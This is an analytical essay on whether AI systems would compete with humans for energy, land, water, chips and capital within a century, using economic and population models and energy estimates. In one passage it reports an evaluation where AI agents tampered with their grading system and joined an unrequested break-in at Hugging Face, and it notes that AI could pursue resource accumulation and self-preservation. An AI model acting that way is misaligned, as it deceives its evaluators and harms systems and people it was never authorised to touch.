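# Whether artificial minds would compete with humans for resources, and whether that rivalry is a century away

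## What the claim says and how to test it

Some writers on artificial intelligence think machines will not compete with humans for resources for at least a hundred years. Others expect the competition within decades, and expect humans to do badly in it. The dispute draws on computer science to estimate when machines will match human ability, on economics to work out who will get the energy, land and income, and on much older arguments about populations that outgrow their food supply. Much of the dispute is between people who are discussing different claims. For example, one person may deny that robots will ever hate us while another predicts that data centres will push up the price of electricity, and both could be right.

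### Artificial minds, rivalry and scarcity

An artificial mind is a machine system able to do most of the mental work a human can do, whether or not it is conscious. The nearest term in the literature is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines as the ability of AI systems to perform all the tasks that humans can perform. By this stricter definition, a system that could do the work of accountants and programmers but could not mend a boiler would not be AGI, but it would still be an artificial mind and would still need electricity.

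Two parties are rivals for a resource when both need it and it is scarce, meaning there is too little of it for all the uses anyone has for it. More for one then leaves less for the other. Rivals don't have to dislike each other, or even know that the other exists. Two towns on the same river, for example, are rivals for its water in a dry year. Some scarcity is harder to relieve than others. Chips may be short this year, but factories can make more, whereas investment cannot increase the supply of land. Economists call an input like land a fixed factor.

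Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, puts humans and machines into one set of equations. Both supply labour, and both absorb output to maintain themselves, improve themselves or multiply. In simplified form:

X_h + X_m = Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

X_h and X_m are what humans and machines use, and Y is total output. Output depends on human labour L_h and machine labour L_m, each multiplied by its productivity A, and on a fixed factor T such as land or energy.

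Humans cannot use what machines absorb, but they can still gain if the machines raise output enough. If output is 100 and machines absorb 20, humans have 80. If machines then absorb 35 and output stays at 100, humans have only 65, but if the extra machines raise output to 130, humans have 95. Korinek allows for both outcomes, with competition over resources when machine productivity is low and symbiosis when it is higher. The danger comes from T, because machine labour cannot make more of it, and Korinek names the scarcity of such factors as the mechanism that endangers humanity. His framework contains no estimates for any real economy.

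A resource with no visible shortage today may also become scarce well within the century that the claim covers. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) suggest that AI could raise growth in electricity demand from 3 percent a year to 15 percent. Over a hundred years, 3 percent growth multiplies demand by about 19, and 15 percent growth multiplies it by about 1.2 million. The arithmetic is sound, although nobody should expect the higher rate to last that long, and Smith works for Blue Origin, a space company with an interest in the idea that growth must leave the planet.

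### Use, acquisition and conflict

Machines can use resources for their owners, acquire resources for their own ends, or fight humans for resources. People arguing about rivalry often switch between these three cases without saying so.

Machines already use resources on behalf of their owners. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek remarks in the second part of Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, which puts technology companies' spending on server farms at $20 billion in 2018. This use becomes rivalry when it raises the price of something other people need. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) describes how prices could climb if the economy grows enormously while food stays subject to environmental limits. People with relatively small incomes may then be unable to afford essentials, or even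 to survive. The paper's precedent is the part biofuels played in recent famines, which the motorists who used them did not intend.

A machine acquires resources for its own ends when it gathers them because its goals require them, without an owner having asked. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, list resource accumulation, self-preservation and self-improvement among the intermediate objectives that serve almost any final objective. The psychologists Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin, writing in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short answers to a question posed by the website Edge, argue that machines would first have to control their own access to electricity and bandwidth. They would then compete with one another for a limited supply. Tracy and Laurin do not include humans in that competition, but humans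 use the same electricity.

Competition may not even require goals. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat families of AI models as populations that compete for capital, attention and compute (chips and the time to run them). Models whose behaviour leads to more copies become more common, whether or not they aim to be copied.

In practice, the line between owners' goals and machines' goals is blurry. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their activity on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 also helped break into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had set the task but had not asked for the break-in.

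Films have made open conflict the most familiar case. Korinek distinguishes between competition within property rights and competition outside them. Within them, a machine could gain control of resources by being more productive or more patient than humans; outside them, it could do so through superior cunning or brute force. Showing that open conflict is unlikely does not make the other two possibilities less likely. Treating it as if it did is probably the most common misuse of reassuring statements about AI, including some of those below.

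### The grounds for expecting a century without rivalry

There are four:

- Date: artificial minds will not exist by then.
- Cost: they will exist, but will cost too much to matter.
- Needs: they will need or want other things than humans do.
- Ownership: humans will own and direct them, so whatever the machines use, they will use for us.

Of the grounds for the claim, date has the most statements behind it, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks is its best-known defender. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He was ruling out a sentient machine with intentions of its own, and he did not discuss resources. In *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum asked when computers would be as capable as the brain. Brooks instead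 considered when machines would be recognizably as intelligent *and as conscious* as humans, and answered "well over 100 years", maybe many hundred. In an essay on his own site, he referred readers to those answers as his position.

The change of question matters because machines that are both as intelligent and as conscious as humans cannot arrive before machines that are merely as intelligent. Brooks's date is therefore at best a latest date for artificial minds, which could arrive decades earlier without proving him wrong. Better evidence for the claim is the guess he gave the writer Martin Ford in 2018. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reports that Brooks thought humanlike intelligence might arrive by 2200.

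Other statements support the claim less strongly than their reputation suggests. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in an extract from his book *2062* on Scroll.in, expects computers to take at least half a century to match humans, and adds that it "might even be a century or more". Only the far end of that range supports the claim. Walsh spends most of the extract arguing against a runaway process in which machines redesign themselves into something far beyond us, but enough machines of ordinary human ability could compete with humans without it. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, writing for Project Syndicate in February 2017, called AGI "a pipe dream" that is "certainly not in our foreseeable future", but gave no number of years. The physicist Freeman Dyson said much the same of thinking machines in the Edge collection, also without a number, and added that he was often wrong.

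In *Self-Aware AI*, the writer Rolf Dobelli (2015) gives the boldest estimate, that self-aware machines are more than a thousand years away. He reasons that evolution needed about two billion years and much of the Earth's biomass to get from complex cells to human thought. Evolution in silicon might run a hundred or a thousand times faster, he argues, but would still take roughly a million years. This calculation covers only minds that evolve without a designer. In the same essay, he expects AI to serve as virtual doctors, psychotherapists and insurance sellers within a couple of decades. Machines that can do these jobs are well on the way to being artificial minds in the sense that matters here, so his thousand-year estimate should not count as evidence for a late date.

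Even so, a date a century away was not eccentric for its time. Ford asked the AI researchers he interviewed for *Architects of Intelligence* when human-level AI would arrive. According to the book extract on Packt, which calls the survey "very informal", five declined to guess and the other 18 gave dates from 2029 to 2200, the latest being Brooks's. Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* gives the average as 2099. But that was 81 years away in 2018, so the average guess in a fairly cautious group was less than a century, and the group answered before the large language models of the 2020s.

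Brooks also estimated in 2014 that an AI with a will of its own would most likely take centuries of work. That estimate is in tension with the conclusion he drew from a study of 95 past predictions about human-level AI, which was that "no one knows, they just guess", and he told everybody to relax. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. The reply quotes Kaj Sotala, one of the two researchers behind the study, who concluded instead that if nobody knows, nobody should be confident in either direction. An observer in 1850 had good reason to doubt that aeroplanes would come within 60 years, but not to announce that they were centuries away. This reasoning seems logically right to me, and it applies equally to anyone who is sure that artificial minds are close.

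The remaining grounds, cost and needs, have fewer defenders. The clearest defender of the cost ground is the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that cost will constrain the emulation of human thinking in other media (Kelly 2017). The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber defended the needs ground when he told IEEE Spectrum that most very capable AIs would be drawn to space, since the Earth's biosphere gets less than a billionth of the sun's light. But he rejected the date ground, because he expected computers to match the brain "soon".

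On ownership, the writer Nicholas Carr expected thinking machines to keep doing what their programmers tell them, in his answer to the Edge question on his blog Rough Type (2015). Dobelli called them "our slaves". The economist Robin Hanson told IEEE Spectrum that machines would displace humans from almost all jobs, but that humans would own most of the capital and so collectively get rich very fast.

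The word "collectively" is important there, because someone who owns no capital gets no share of that wealth unless someone gives it to them. If ownership holds, it prevents machines from acquiring resources for their own ends, but it doesn't stop one person's machines from outbidding another person for land or power.

### Why the date matters more than the other grounds

The astronomer Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, thought that people disagreed about how fast change would come but hardly at all about its direction. If he is right, the case that rivalry is a century away must rest mostly on the date ground. That is also the only ground that could establish the claim by itself, because if no artificial mind exists before 2126, none can compete with humans before then.

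Once artificial minds arrive, at least one of the other barriers (cost, needs or ownership) must prevent rivalry in every year until a century from now. A high price in 2035 is weak evidence about 2085. Suppose, for illustration, that minds arrive in 30 years, that ownership is then the only barrier left, and that it has a 10 percent chance of failing in each decade. The chance that it survives the remaining seven decades is 0.9^7, or about 48 percent. If minds arrived tomorrow, it would have to survive all ten decades, and the chance would be 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. A 90 percent chance of lasting the full century would require a failure rate of about 1 percent per decade.

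Human ownership of AIs could end without a revolt. Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, sketches a path for AI from tool to adviser to agent to autonomous actor. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AI agents many of the rights of human adults, including self-ownership and the right to enter contracts. In Lo and Zhao's model, human control can establish behaviour that benefits humans, but that behaviour erodes after the restrictions end unless humans keep rewarding it. This result comes from a mathematical model and may not hold in the real world. Still, anyone who bases a hundred-year forecast on ownership needs to explain why it would last.

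### The opposing case

Those who expect rivalry sooner argue that artificial minds would have three advantages that reinforce one another: low cost, easy copying and long life. Hanson holds that computers as capable as brains will be cheaper than brains, and that factories can make them quickly. Human labour stayed valuable during the industrial age because it was scarce. In the age of AI, as *The economics of transformative AI* puts it, labour can be reproduced by "starting up another server farm", and the new machines compete with human workers. Software does not age, so a trained system need not retire and take its skills with it. Artificial minds would stay rare if they were cheap but impossible to copy, or easy to copy but very expensive to run. A mind with all three advantages could underbid a human worker, multiply as long as it earned enough to cover its costs, and keep what it or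 its owner had gained.

### The tests, in order

The claim fails if there is a year before 2126 in which none of the four grounds holds. No single test below can show that, but each can weaken the claim. The date comes last because it depends on what kind of machine would count as a rival, at what cost and in what numbers. In the table, a human-equivalent is the amount of running AI that does the work of one skilled person.

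| Question | Answer that would tell against the claim | What the claim would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Do humans and artificial minds need the same scarce things? | Yes, for at least one thing that humans cannot do without | The needs ground |
| What does a human-equivalent cost to run? | Less than a human worker, at some point this century | The cost ground |
| How fast could artificial minds multiply? | Fast enough to rival the human workforce in size within decades | The hope that they stay too few to matter |
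| What does an unlimited lifespan add? | A lasting advantage in building up skill or wealth | The hope that early gains fade |
| Would wages still pay for a human life? | No, market pay falls below what a person needs to live | The ownership ground, for people who own little |
| Would artificial minds seek resources themselves, and would they trade or take? | They would seek them, and human direction would not reliably stop them | The rest of the ownership ground |
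| When could all this happen? | A substantial chance before 2126 | The date ground |

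## Finding out which resources humans and artificial minds would both need

Humans and artificial minds would have overlapping needs if machines used even one scarce resource that humans cannot live without. At first sight there are few candidates, since data centres don't need food or housing. In *Will computers revolt?* (2019), Charles Simon says that humans need air, water, food, living space and energy, while artificial minds will need raw materials, factories in which to make more of themselves, and energy. "Energy is the only area where AGIs and humans would necessarily be at odds," he concludes, and he expects thinking machines to compete with one another more than with us.

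Energy is the one resource on both lists, and Simon shows how much could depend on it. People usually make the mistake of treating it as a minor exception because the lists otherwise have so little in common. If a government rationed energy in an acute crisis and many people died, the public would call its decisions hard choices, but it might call identical decisions acts of war if thinking machines made them and always kept enough energy for themselves. Simon doesn't think this is a century away, since he expects AGI within a few decades.

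### Energy and the land it takes

Humans get energy from food, fuel and electricity, and machines also use electricity. The supply of electricity is growing quickly. Fatih Birol heads the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand. He expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity over the next ten years, after 5,000 in the previous ten, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). But transmission lines can take three to five times as long as renewable projects, which need between one and five years, as TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. A region can therefore run short of electricity for years while the world as a whole has plenty.

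*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* argues that, with advanced enough technology, the separate limits on different resources would collapse into one limit on energy. For example, anyone with energy to spare can recover metals that industry has scattered through the environment. This makes Simon's single point of conflict much larger than it looks. If energy can provide metals, fresh water and (through fertiliser, pumps and greenhouses) food, then whoever outbids humans for energy also outbids them for all of these.

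Generating energy also takes land. In *The Limits to AIs*, a blog post written "with Claude", an AI model, the chemist Ugo Bardi expects machines to run mostly on solar power, the most abundant energy source on Earth. He says solar panels would then compete with farms for land, and humans would risk being "paneled out".

Powering the world's data centres with solar panels in 2030 would take a negligible amount of land compared with farming. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 950 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity that year, an average of 108 gigawatts. Bardi estimates that the best sites on Earth receive a year-round average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre. If panels turn a fifth of that into electricity, they yield 40 watts per square metre, and the data centres would need about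 2,700 square kilometres of them, roughly the area of Luxembourg. Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres.

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that data centres' electricity consumption will grow by around 15 percent a year from 2024 to 2030. If that rate continued after 2030, the solar panels needed to power them would cover as much land as all the world's farms and pastures by about 2100.

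The calculation assumes exponential growth, so the starting point has little effect on the date of 2100. If the area needed in 2030 were ten times smaller, the date would be only about 16 years later. The date is not a forecast, because growth will probably slow and the panels would fill the deserts before they reached the wheat fields.

Fusion reactors or power beamed down from orbit would need less land, but nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* identifies this waste heat as a limit that would remain even if fusion worked. In the example above, the machines of 2100 would draw about 1,900 terawatts. Spread over the Earth's whole surface, that is 3.8 watts per square metre, which has about the same warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

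### Water, minerals, chips and capital

Data centres use water mainly for cooling, and closed cooling systems need little water but more electricity. Humans can replace water from rivers and wells by desalinating seawater, which takes three or four kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. That is cheap for drinking water but expensive for farming, because a tonne of wheat takes more than a thousand cubic metres. Water is also heavy and costly to move, so rivalry over it is local. A town on a dry plateau could lose water to a data centre while coastal towns have plenty.

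Minerals offer better support for the view that needs differ. Human bodies are made of elements that are easy to get and that natural cycles recycle. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* points out that most machines depend on materials whose availability is declining, and infers that intelligent devices could become quite costly and that human labour might survive for that reason. This seems to be a serious argument against machines rapidly crowding humans out. However, it considers only what our bodies need, and modern households and the water companies that serve them also depend on copper wiring. Bardi describes a future, which he presents as peaceful coexistence, in which machines mine whatever humans have left in the ground and a smaller human population with simpler technology lives by recycling the ruins of its own civilisation.

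Investment can relieve a shortage of chips, but slowly. AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind, and the IEA expects the current shortage of it to last until at least the end of 2027. People don't need high-bandwidth memory to survive, but its manufacturers also make the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. When they switch a production line to the more expensive kind, they make less ordinary memory, so a shortage that begins in data centres can reach consumers.

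Competition for capital is easy to miss because capital can fund almost anything. The capital spending of five technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and the agency expects it to rise another 75 percent in 2026. The world spends about $400 billion a year on electricity grids, and Infobae reports that this would have to rise by about half to meet the demand expected by 2030. Technology companies can no longer fund their data centres from their own balance sheets alone, so they now raise money in the same capital markets as everyone else. The supply of capital is not fixed, since savings grow with the economy, but in any one year money spent on servers is not available for power lines.

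### Resources beyond the Earth

Schmidhuber expects very capable AIs to be drawn to space. He accepts that machines need energy but doubts that they would want ours. In a June 2017 speech, reproduced in part in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said that most resources "are not in our thin film of biosphere but out there in space", and he expected AIs to begin expanding into space this century. He gives the same reason for not being worried in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, although he grants that robots "do get hungry" and must secure their power supply.

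Bardi is right about the quantities. A solar panel in orbit receives 1,360 watts per square metre without nights or clouds. That is about seven times what the best sites on the ground receive, and he thinks the effective advantage is closer to ten or fifteen times. But people often don't start by using a resource where it is most plentiful, and plenty in one place may not lower prices in another. Empty land in Siberia, for example, has not lowered rents in London. Artificial minds will start out on Earth, next to its mines, factories and power lines, and leaving the planet takes energy and equipment that they would first have to gather here. They, or their owners, have reason to keep using the Earth until the next unit of energy costs more here than in space. Rising prices on Earth would make space worthwhile, but humans would have to pay those prices too.

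Space therefore limits how expensive energy can become, but energy could still be too expensive for many people. A defender of Schmidhuber can answer that the limit need not be high. The Earth contains only about 0.0003 percent of the solar system's mass, so humans would just have to make it slightly harder to exploit than an asteroid. This would work if humans could enforce their claim to the Earth, but then their control would do much more than the difference in needs to prevent the rivalry.

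Bardi gives a geographical reason why machines might leave much of the Earth alone. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people have ever lived, and between 30 and 40 percent of the ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for humans. He compares the boundary to a treeline, above which grass survives because trees cannot. He acknowledges that panels could cover the cloudier land at lower efficiency, but he calls the competition for land "transient" because he expects machines to move to space. Even a transition that is short in evolutionary terms could last a few decades, and a family that cannot afford food would starve within months.

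Schmidhuber's second reassurance, in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, is that most beings are mostly interested in beings like themselves, so very intelligent AIs will care about other AIs much as frogs care about other frogs. He adds that humans are smarter than ants but have not wiped them out, and that all the ants together still weigh about as much as all the people.

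Schmidhuber may be right that artificial minds would take little interest in humans, but that wouldn't prevent competition for resources. Builders pour concrete over ants' nests without taking any interest in ants. His remarks in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* are also less comforting. He expects users to give AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with those of humans, and says that physical laws and the availability of physical resources will eventually determine which goals help AIs to multiply.

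### How a small overlap can crowd humans out

In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, into one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. The general rule, which biologists call competitive exclusion, is that two species cannot coexist indefinitely if the same resource limits both. Bardi applies this rule to humans and AIs. But two species can share a food and both survive if something else limits each population.

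The standard way to work out such a contest is a pair of equations known as the two-species Lotka-Volterra model. For humans (H) and machines (M) they are:

dH/dt = r_H H (1 − (H + aM) / K_H)

dM/dt = r_M M (1 − (M + bH) / K_M)

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the two populations change. K_H and K_M are the carrying capacities, the numbers of humans and machines that the available resources could sustain if the other population were absent, and r_H and r_M are the growth rates when resources are plentiful. The number a measures how much each machine reduces the resources available to humans, so if a is 0.05, each machine takes what would have supported a twentieth of a person. The number b measures how much each human reduces the resources available to machines.

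Suppose the Earth could support 10 billion humans or 100 billion machines, and that each human takes the place of one machine, so that b is 1. Each population stops changing when its bracket reaches zero, which gives two conditions:

H + aM = 10

M + H = 100

If a is 0.05, substituting M = 100 − H into the first condition gives H + 5 − 0.05H = 10, so about 5.3 billion humans and 94.7 billion machines coexist. Although each machine takes only a twentieth of what a person needs, together the machines reduce the human population by almost half.

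If a is 0.2, each machine uses a fifth of the resources that would support one person, so 100 billion machines use enough to support 20 billion people. The Earth could support only 10 billion people even without machines, so the human population falls to zero. The threshold for a is K_H / K_M, the number of people the Earth could support divided by the number of machines it could support, which is 0.1 here.

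| Cost of one machine to humans (a) | Humans in the end (billions) | Machines in the end (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (machines help) | 14.3 | 85.7 |
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 9.1 | 90.9 |
| 0.05 | 5.3 | 94.7 |
| 0.09 | 1.1 | 98.9 |
| 0.1 or more | 0 | 100 |

If the Earth could support 1,000 billion machines instead of 100 billion, the tipping point would drop to 0.01, so machines would reach it if each took a hundredth of what one person needs. Anyone who argues that different needs would keep humans and machines from competing therefore has to show that the overlap is small relative to the number of machines.

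The model is most misleading when it represents machines as a wild species. *Paramecium* divides whenever it has food, but people have to build each machine and pay for its electricity, and they can decide not to. Simon expects that thinking machines, which lack an evolved drive to reproduce, would settle on whatever population suited them. He may be right about the machines, but owners who profit from each additional machine have a reason to keep building more.

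The model also holds a and the carrying capacities constant, but laws and inventions change them. A rule that reserved farmland for food would lower a. Machines that improved harvests enough would push a below zero, as in the first row of the table, where humans end up better off than they would be alone. Human populations also don't always grow to the limit of their food supply, since birth rates have fallen in countries where food is abundant. It is safer to read H as the number of people that the remaining resources could support. The equations can't give a date without realistic growth rates, which the example lacks.

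We can apply the model to real data by checking whether the same thing limits both populations. At present it mostly doesn't. Apart from slow grid connections, the main constraints on data centres are shortages of chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, and none of these shortages limits how many humans can live. This is good evidence for little overlap today but weaker evidence about 2050, because companies are spending heavily to remove these bottlenecks. The IEA thinks that if they succeed, electricity demand could exceed its central projection after 2030. As chips become more plentiful, energy is more likely to become the limit on the machines.

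### What the owners of machines compete for today

So far, the competition is between people, some of whom own or rent many machines. Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024. This was 1.7 percent of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, and it includes data centres that store photographs and process payments. The IEA's projections for 2030 have risen slightly, from 945 TWh in its 2025 report to 950 TWh in 2026 and then, as Asianet Newsable reports, to 1,000 TWh in the latest *World Energy Outlook*. Each projection is about 3 percent of world demand.

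A share of 3 percent is small, and AI is not already taking the world's electricity. But shares of growth are a better measure of competition than shares of the total, because new users compete for new supply. World demand grew by 3 percent in 2025, or about 830 TWh. Data centres accounted for about 70 TWh of that increase, or 8 percent, which is around five times their share of total demand.

Energy consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025, even though, by the IEA's estimate, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. Over the same period, people have taken up video generation, reasoning and AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text generation.

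Competition for electricity is also concentrated in particular places, which world averages don't show. The IEA is tracking 93 large AI sites, which had reached about 17 gigawatts by September 2026. When complete, they could need about 50 gigawatts, which TechRadar compares to the demand of Great Britain. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data-centre capacity than the grids can now support, although the IEA does not expect them to build all of it. Infobae reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting for a grid connection. These include power plants and batteries as well as large consumers, so the wait delays both new supply and new demand.

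It is not clear that households pay more as a result. According to TechRadar, the IEA says the available evidence has not established a consistent link between growth in data-centre capacity and higher electricity prices. A simple example shows why data centres can either raise or lower prices. Suppose a grid has costs of $10 billion a year, all of them fixed, and sells 100 TWh a year, so the price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

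- **The grid has spare capacity.** New data centres buy 10 TWh from existing plants and lines. The same $10 billion now covers 110 TWh, and the price falls to 9.1 cents. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year saves about $91.
- **The grid has to expand and everyone shares the cost.** The data centres require another $2 billion a year of lines and power stations. The price rises to 10.9 cents, and the same household pays about $91 more.
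- **The grid has to expand and the data centres pay for it.** They cover the extra $2 billion on top of the normal price, and the household keeps its saving.

In the first case electricity was not scarce, so there was no rivalry. In the other two it was scarce, and who paid depended on the rules for sharing costs. The IEA likewise says that policymakers ultimately decide how costs are divided. A finding of no consistent effect is therefore compatible with sharply higher bills in some places and lower ones in others, so it does not prove that data centres never raise prices. A jump in bills in one region is also not enough to show that they raise prices everywhere.

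Some developers are trying to avoid the queue for grid connections by generating their own power. The IEA estimates that data centres could be running 15 to 27 gigawatts of gas-fired plant by 2030, mostly in the United States. To supply power reliably, these plants need 30 to 70 percent more equipment than demand alone would require. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, and turbines are now in short supply too. A data centre with its own power station may not draw on the local grid, but it still competes for turbines with the utilities that supply everyone else.

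## Comparing what a human and an artificial mind cost to run

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than most old light bulbs. *Autonomous robots and the SP theory of intelligence* (2014), one of several works that compare this with a computer's needs, quotes an estimate that a conventional machine of comparable capacity would need gigawatts of electricity and as much room as a football field. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear reactor. If every artificial mind needed its own power station, the world could run very few of them, and nobody would use one for routine work such as accounting.

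In *What, Me Worry?*, the physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015) used this gap to calculate when computers would match the brain's efficiency. He estimated that a computer with the capability of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts (10 trillion watts), which was within a factor of two of all the power humanity used. He put the brain at 10 watts, so computers were a trillion times less efficient. A trillion is about 2^40, so computers would need 40 doublings in efficiency to catch up. At one doubling every three years, that would take 120 years, until 2135.

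Unlike most forecasts of a century without rivalry, this one includes arithmetic that readers can check. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), a reply to Krauss, points out that we don't have to keep building computers the way we do now. The date also depends heavily on the doubling time. The paper's blog version cites a faster trend, in which the energy cost of a computation halves every 1.57 years. At that rate, forty doublings of efficiency would take 63 years, and the date would be 2078.

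### Stiefel and Coggan's energy limit

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a far larger number. They start from a real simulation of brain tissue and estimate the power needed to run a superintelligence, meaning a machine significantly more intelligent than humans.

1. Intelligence is the product of a very large number of computations. A machine can therefore equal a human only by doing computation of the same complexity at the same speed, and clever programming offers no shortcut.
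2. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail, used 270 kilowatts (kW) to simulate 10 million neurons. One second of brain activity took more than eight hours.
3. A mouse has ten times that many neurons, and a human has a thousand times as many as a mouse. A simulated human brain would therefore draw 2.7 gigawatts.
4. A real one uses 12 watts. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that brains are about 900 million times more efficient than computers.
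5. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than life. Multiplying by this delay raises the brain's advantage to 2.7 × 10^13.
6. A superintelligence would have to outdo all 8 billion of us together, and by a factor of three, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

They combine these numbers in one equation:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s = 12 W × (2.7 × 10^13) × (8 × 10^9) × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10^24 W

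Here f is the brain's efficiency advantage, G is the number of brains to outdo and s is the margin. The machine would need about 2 percent of the sun's output. To outdo only one person, it would still need 970 TW, roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on current computer architectures, although they think machines modelled more closely on biology might avoid this limit.

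The fourth step divides 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and gets 900 million, but the correct result is 225 million, so both answers should be a quarter as large. A simulated human brain running at normal speed would then draw 81 TW. That is still about four times the world's total energy use of roughly 20 TW, so correcting the error doesn't make the simulation feasible.

The assumptions matter much more. *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), a preprint of the same argument by Stiefel and Coggan, counts only the 8 million brains' worth of effort that goes into planning and coordinating human activity. The preprint's most optimistic case assumes that one brain's worth of intelligence is enough and that a simplified emulation is a thousand times more efficient than a simulation. The result is 10^13 watts, almost a trillion times less than the published estimate. Stiefel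 and Coggan compare their equation to the Drake equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and invite readers to put in their own values.

### What a brain simulation measures

Machines of ordinary human ability could also be rivals, so G and s can both be 1 here, which gives 81 TW per human-equivalent. This number depends almost entirely on the first step, that equal intelligence requires equal computation.

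Stiefel and Coggan defend this step by comparing a car with an ox, which work differently but need the same energy to pull a cart a given distance. Thinking doesn't seem to be like that, because the amount of computation a problem takes depends on the method. By their own figures, the supercomputer Frontier uses about 12 trillionths of a joule per arithmetical operation. A person who takes 20 seconds to do one multiplication uses 240 joules of brain energy, about 19 trillion times as much. Brains and computers are both very inefficient at imitating each other, so the reasoning that led Stiefel and Coggan to their conclusion could also lead to the opposite one, that computers are trillions of times more efficient than brains.

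*Energetics of the brain and AI* illustrates this with sorting. A computer sorts a thousand items almost instantly, while a person might need an hour. Even a machine that does imitate neurons can leave out much of their detail. One standard model of a neuron takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, while a simpler model that may reproduce the right behaviour takes 13 operations.

Stiefel and Coggan would reply that sorting, finding a way through a maze and writing text are limited skills. They think only a machine that replicates the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation, equals a human. It is reasonable to doubt that a machine with limited skills can do everything a person does, but that doubt is about what AI can do, and measuring how much power a brain simulation uses can't settle it.

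We don't know how much computation a brain performs. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts it at about 10^16 calculations a second. *Energetics of the brain and AI* gives a range starting at 10^13, a median of 10^18 from the research group AI Impacts, and 4 × 10^20, which is implied by Krauss's 10 TW. The table shows what the electricity for each rate would cost on a machine as efficient as Frontier, at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

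| Operations per second | Power needed | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 125 W | 1 cent |
| 10^16 | 125 kW | $12.50 |
| 10^18 | 12.5 MW | $1,250 |
| 4 × 10^20 | 5 GW | $500,000 |

Depending on the row of the table, an artificial mind needs about as much power as a desktop computer uses or as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Chips made for AI need much less energy per operation than the Frontier supercomputer because they calculate less precisely.

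Stiefel and Coggan's argument works best against uploads, hypothetical artificial minds that copy a particular human brain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could become about a million times more efficient before they approach the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit. That improvement would cut the power needed for a fully detailed simulation from 81 terawatts to 81 megawatts, which would cost $8,100 an hour. This supports Kevin Kelly's view that cost will constrain the emulation of human thinking. But Stiefel and Coggan grant that leaving out precise biological detail might cut the power by another factor of a thousand, which would lower the cost to $8.10 an hour.

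### Counting the same things on both sides

According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), comparisons of efficiency are meaningful only when people state what they are including and over what period. People most often break this rule by comparing one brain's 20 watts with the power used by an entire data centre. A 100-megawatt data centre that serves 10 million people uses 10 watts per person.

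The 20 watts also leave out most of what a human needs. The brain depends on a body that uses about 120 watts, and the body needs food at night, in childhood and in retirement. If someone lives for 80 years and works 2,000 hours a year for 40 of them, each hour of work has to support 8.76 hours of life. The average person also uses about 2.4 kW around the clock, which is the world's 20 TW divided by its population.

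| What we count for the human | Power per hour of work |
|---|---|
| The brain at work | 20 W |
| The whole body at work | 120 W |
| Food energy for a whole life | 1.05 kW |
| All energy use over a whole life | 21 kW |

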